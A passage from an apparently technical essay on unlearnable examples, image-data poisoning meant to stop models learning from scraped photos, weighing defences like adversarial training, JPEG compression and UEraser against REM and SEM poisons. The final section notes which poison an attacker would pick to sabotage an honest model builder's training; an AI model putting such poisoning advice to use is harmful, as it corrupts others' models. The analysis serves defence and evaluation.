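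Generated images are another possible supplement, but Qin and colleagues, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and the DUNE experiments do not add them to adversarial training. Their effect would probably depend on the generator's training data. Images from a generator trained on clean photographs should act much like extra clean data, while a generator trained on the poisoned set might reproduce the noise.

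### Who needs which defence to fail

Once an owner has published a photograph, the noise in it is fixed, but anyone who scraped it can keep the file and try each new defence as it appears. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give this as one reason why unlearnable examples are unlikely to protect public data, and credit the point to earlier work on facial recognition by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. REM, for example, appeared in 2022, and by the following year compression and UEraser both recovered over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An owner can use a newer poison for later uploads, but that doesn't protect copies already taken.

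Let p be the poison, 𝒟_t the defences known at time t, and A(p, d) the victim's accuracy with defence d. What matters to the owner is

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}_t} A(p,d),$$

which can only rise as 𝒟_t grows. One successful defence is enough to defeat the protection. The average over defences, which *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* uses to rank poisons, is a poor guide for this purpose. By that average SEM looks much stronger than REM, at 40.90% against 52.46%. But the best defence in the same comparison recovers more on SEM than on REM, so a determined scraper would get at either.

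Someone who poisons data to harm an honest model builder has an easier task. The attacker only has to beat the defence the victim actually uses, and often the victim uses none. If the attacker knows that the victim trains adversarially at 4/255, SEM is a good choice, even though JPEG compression would undo it.

The victim's advantage also depends on having some trusted clean images on which to check which defence worked. A few hundred are enough to distinguish 30% accuracy from 80%, but against a stability attack the victim must also measure robust accuracy on them.
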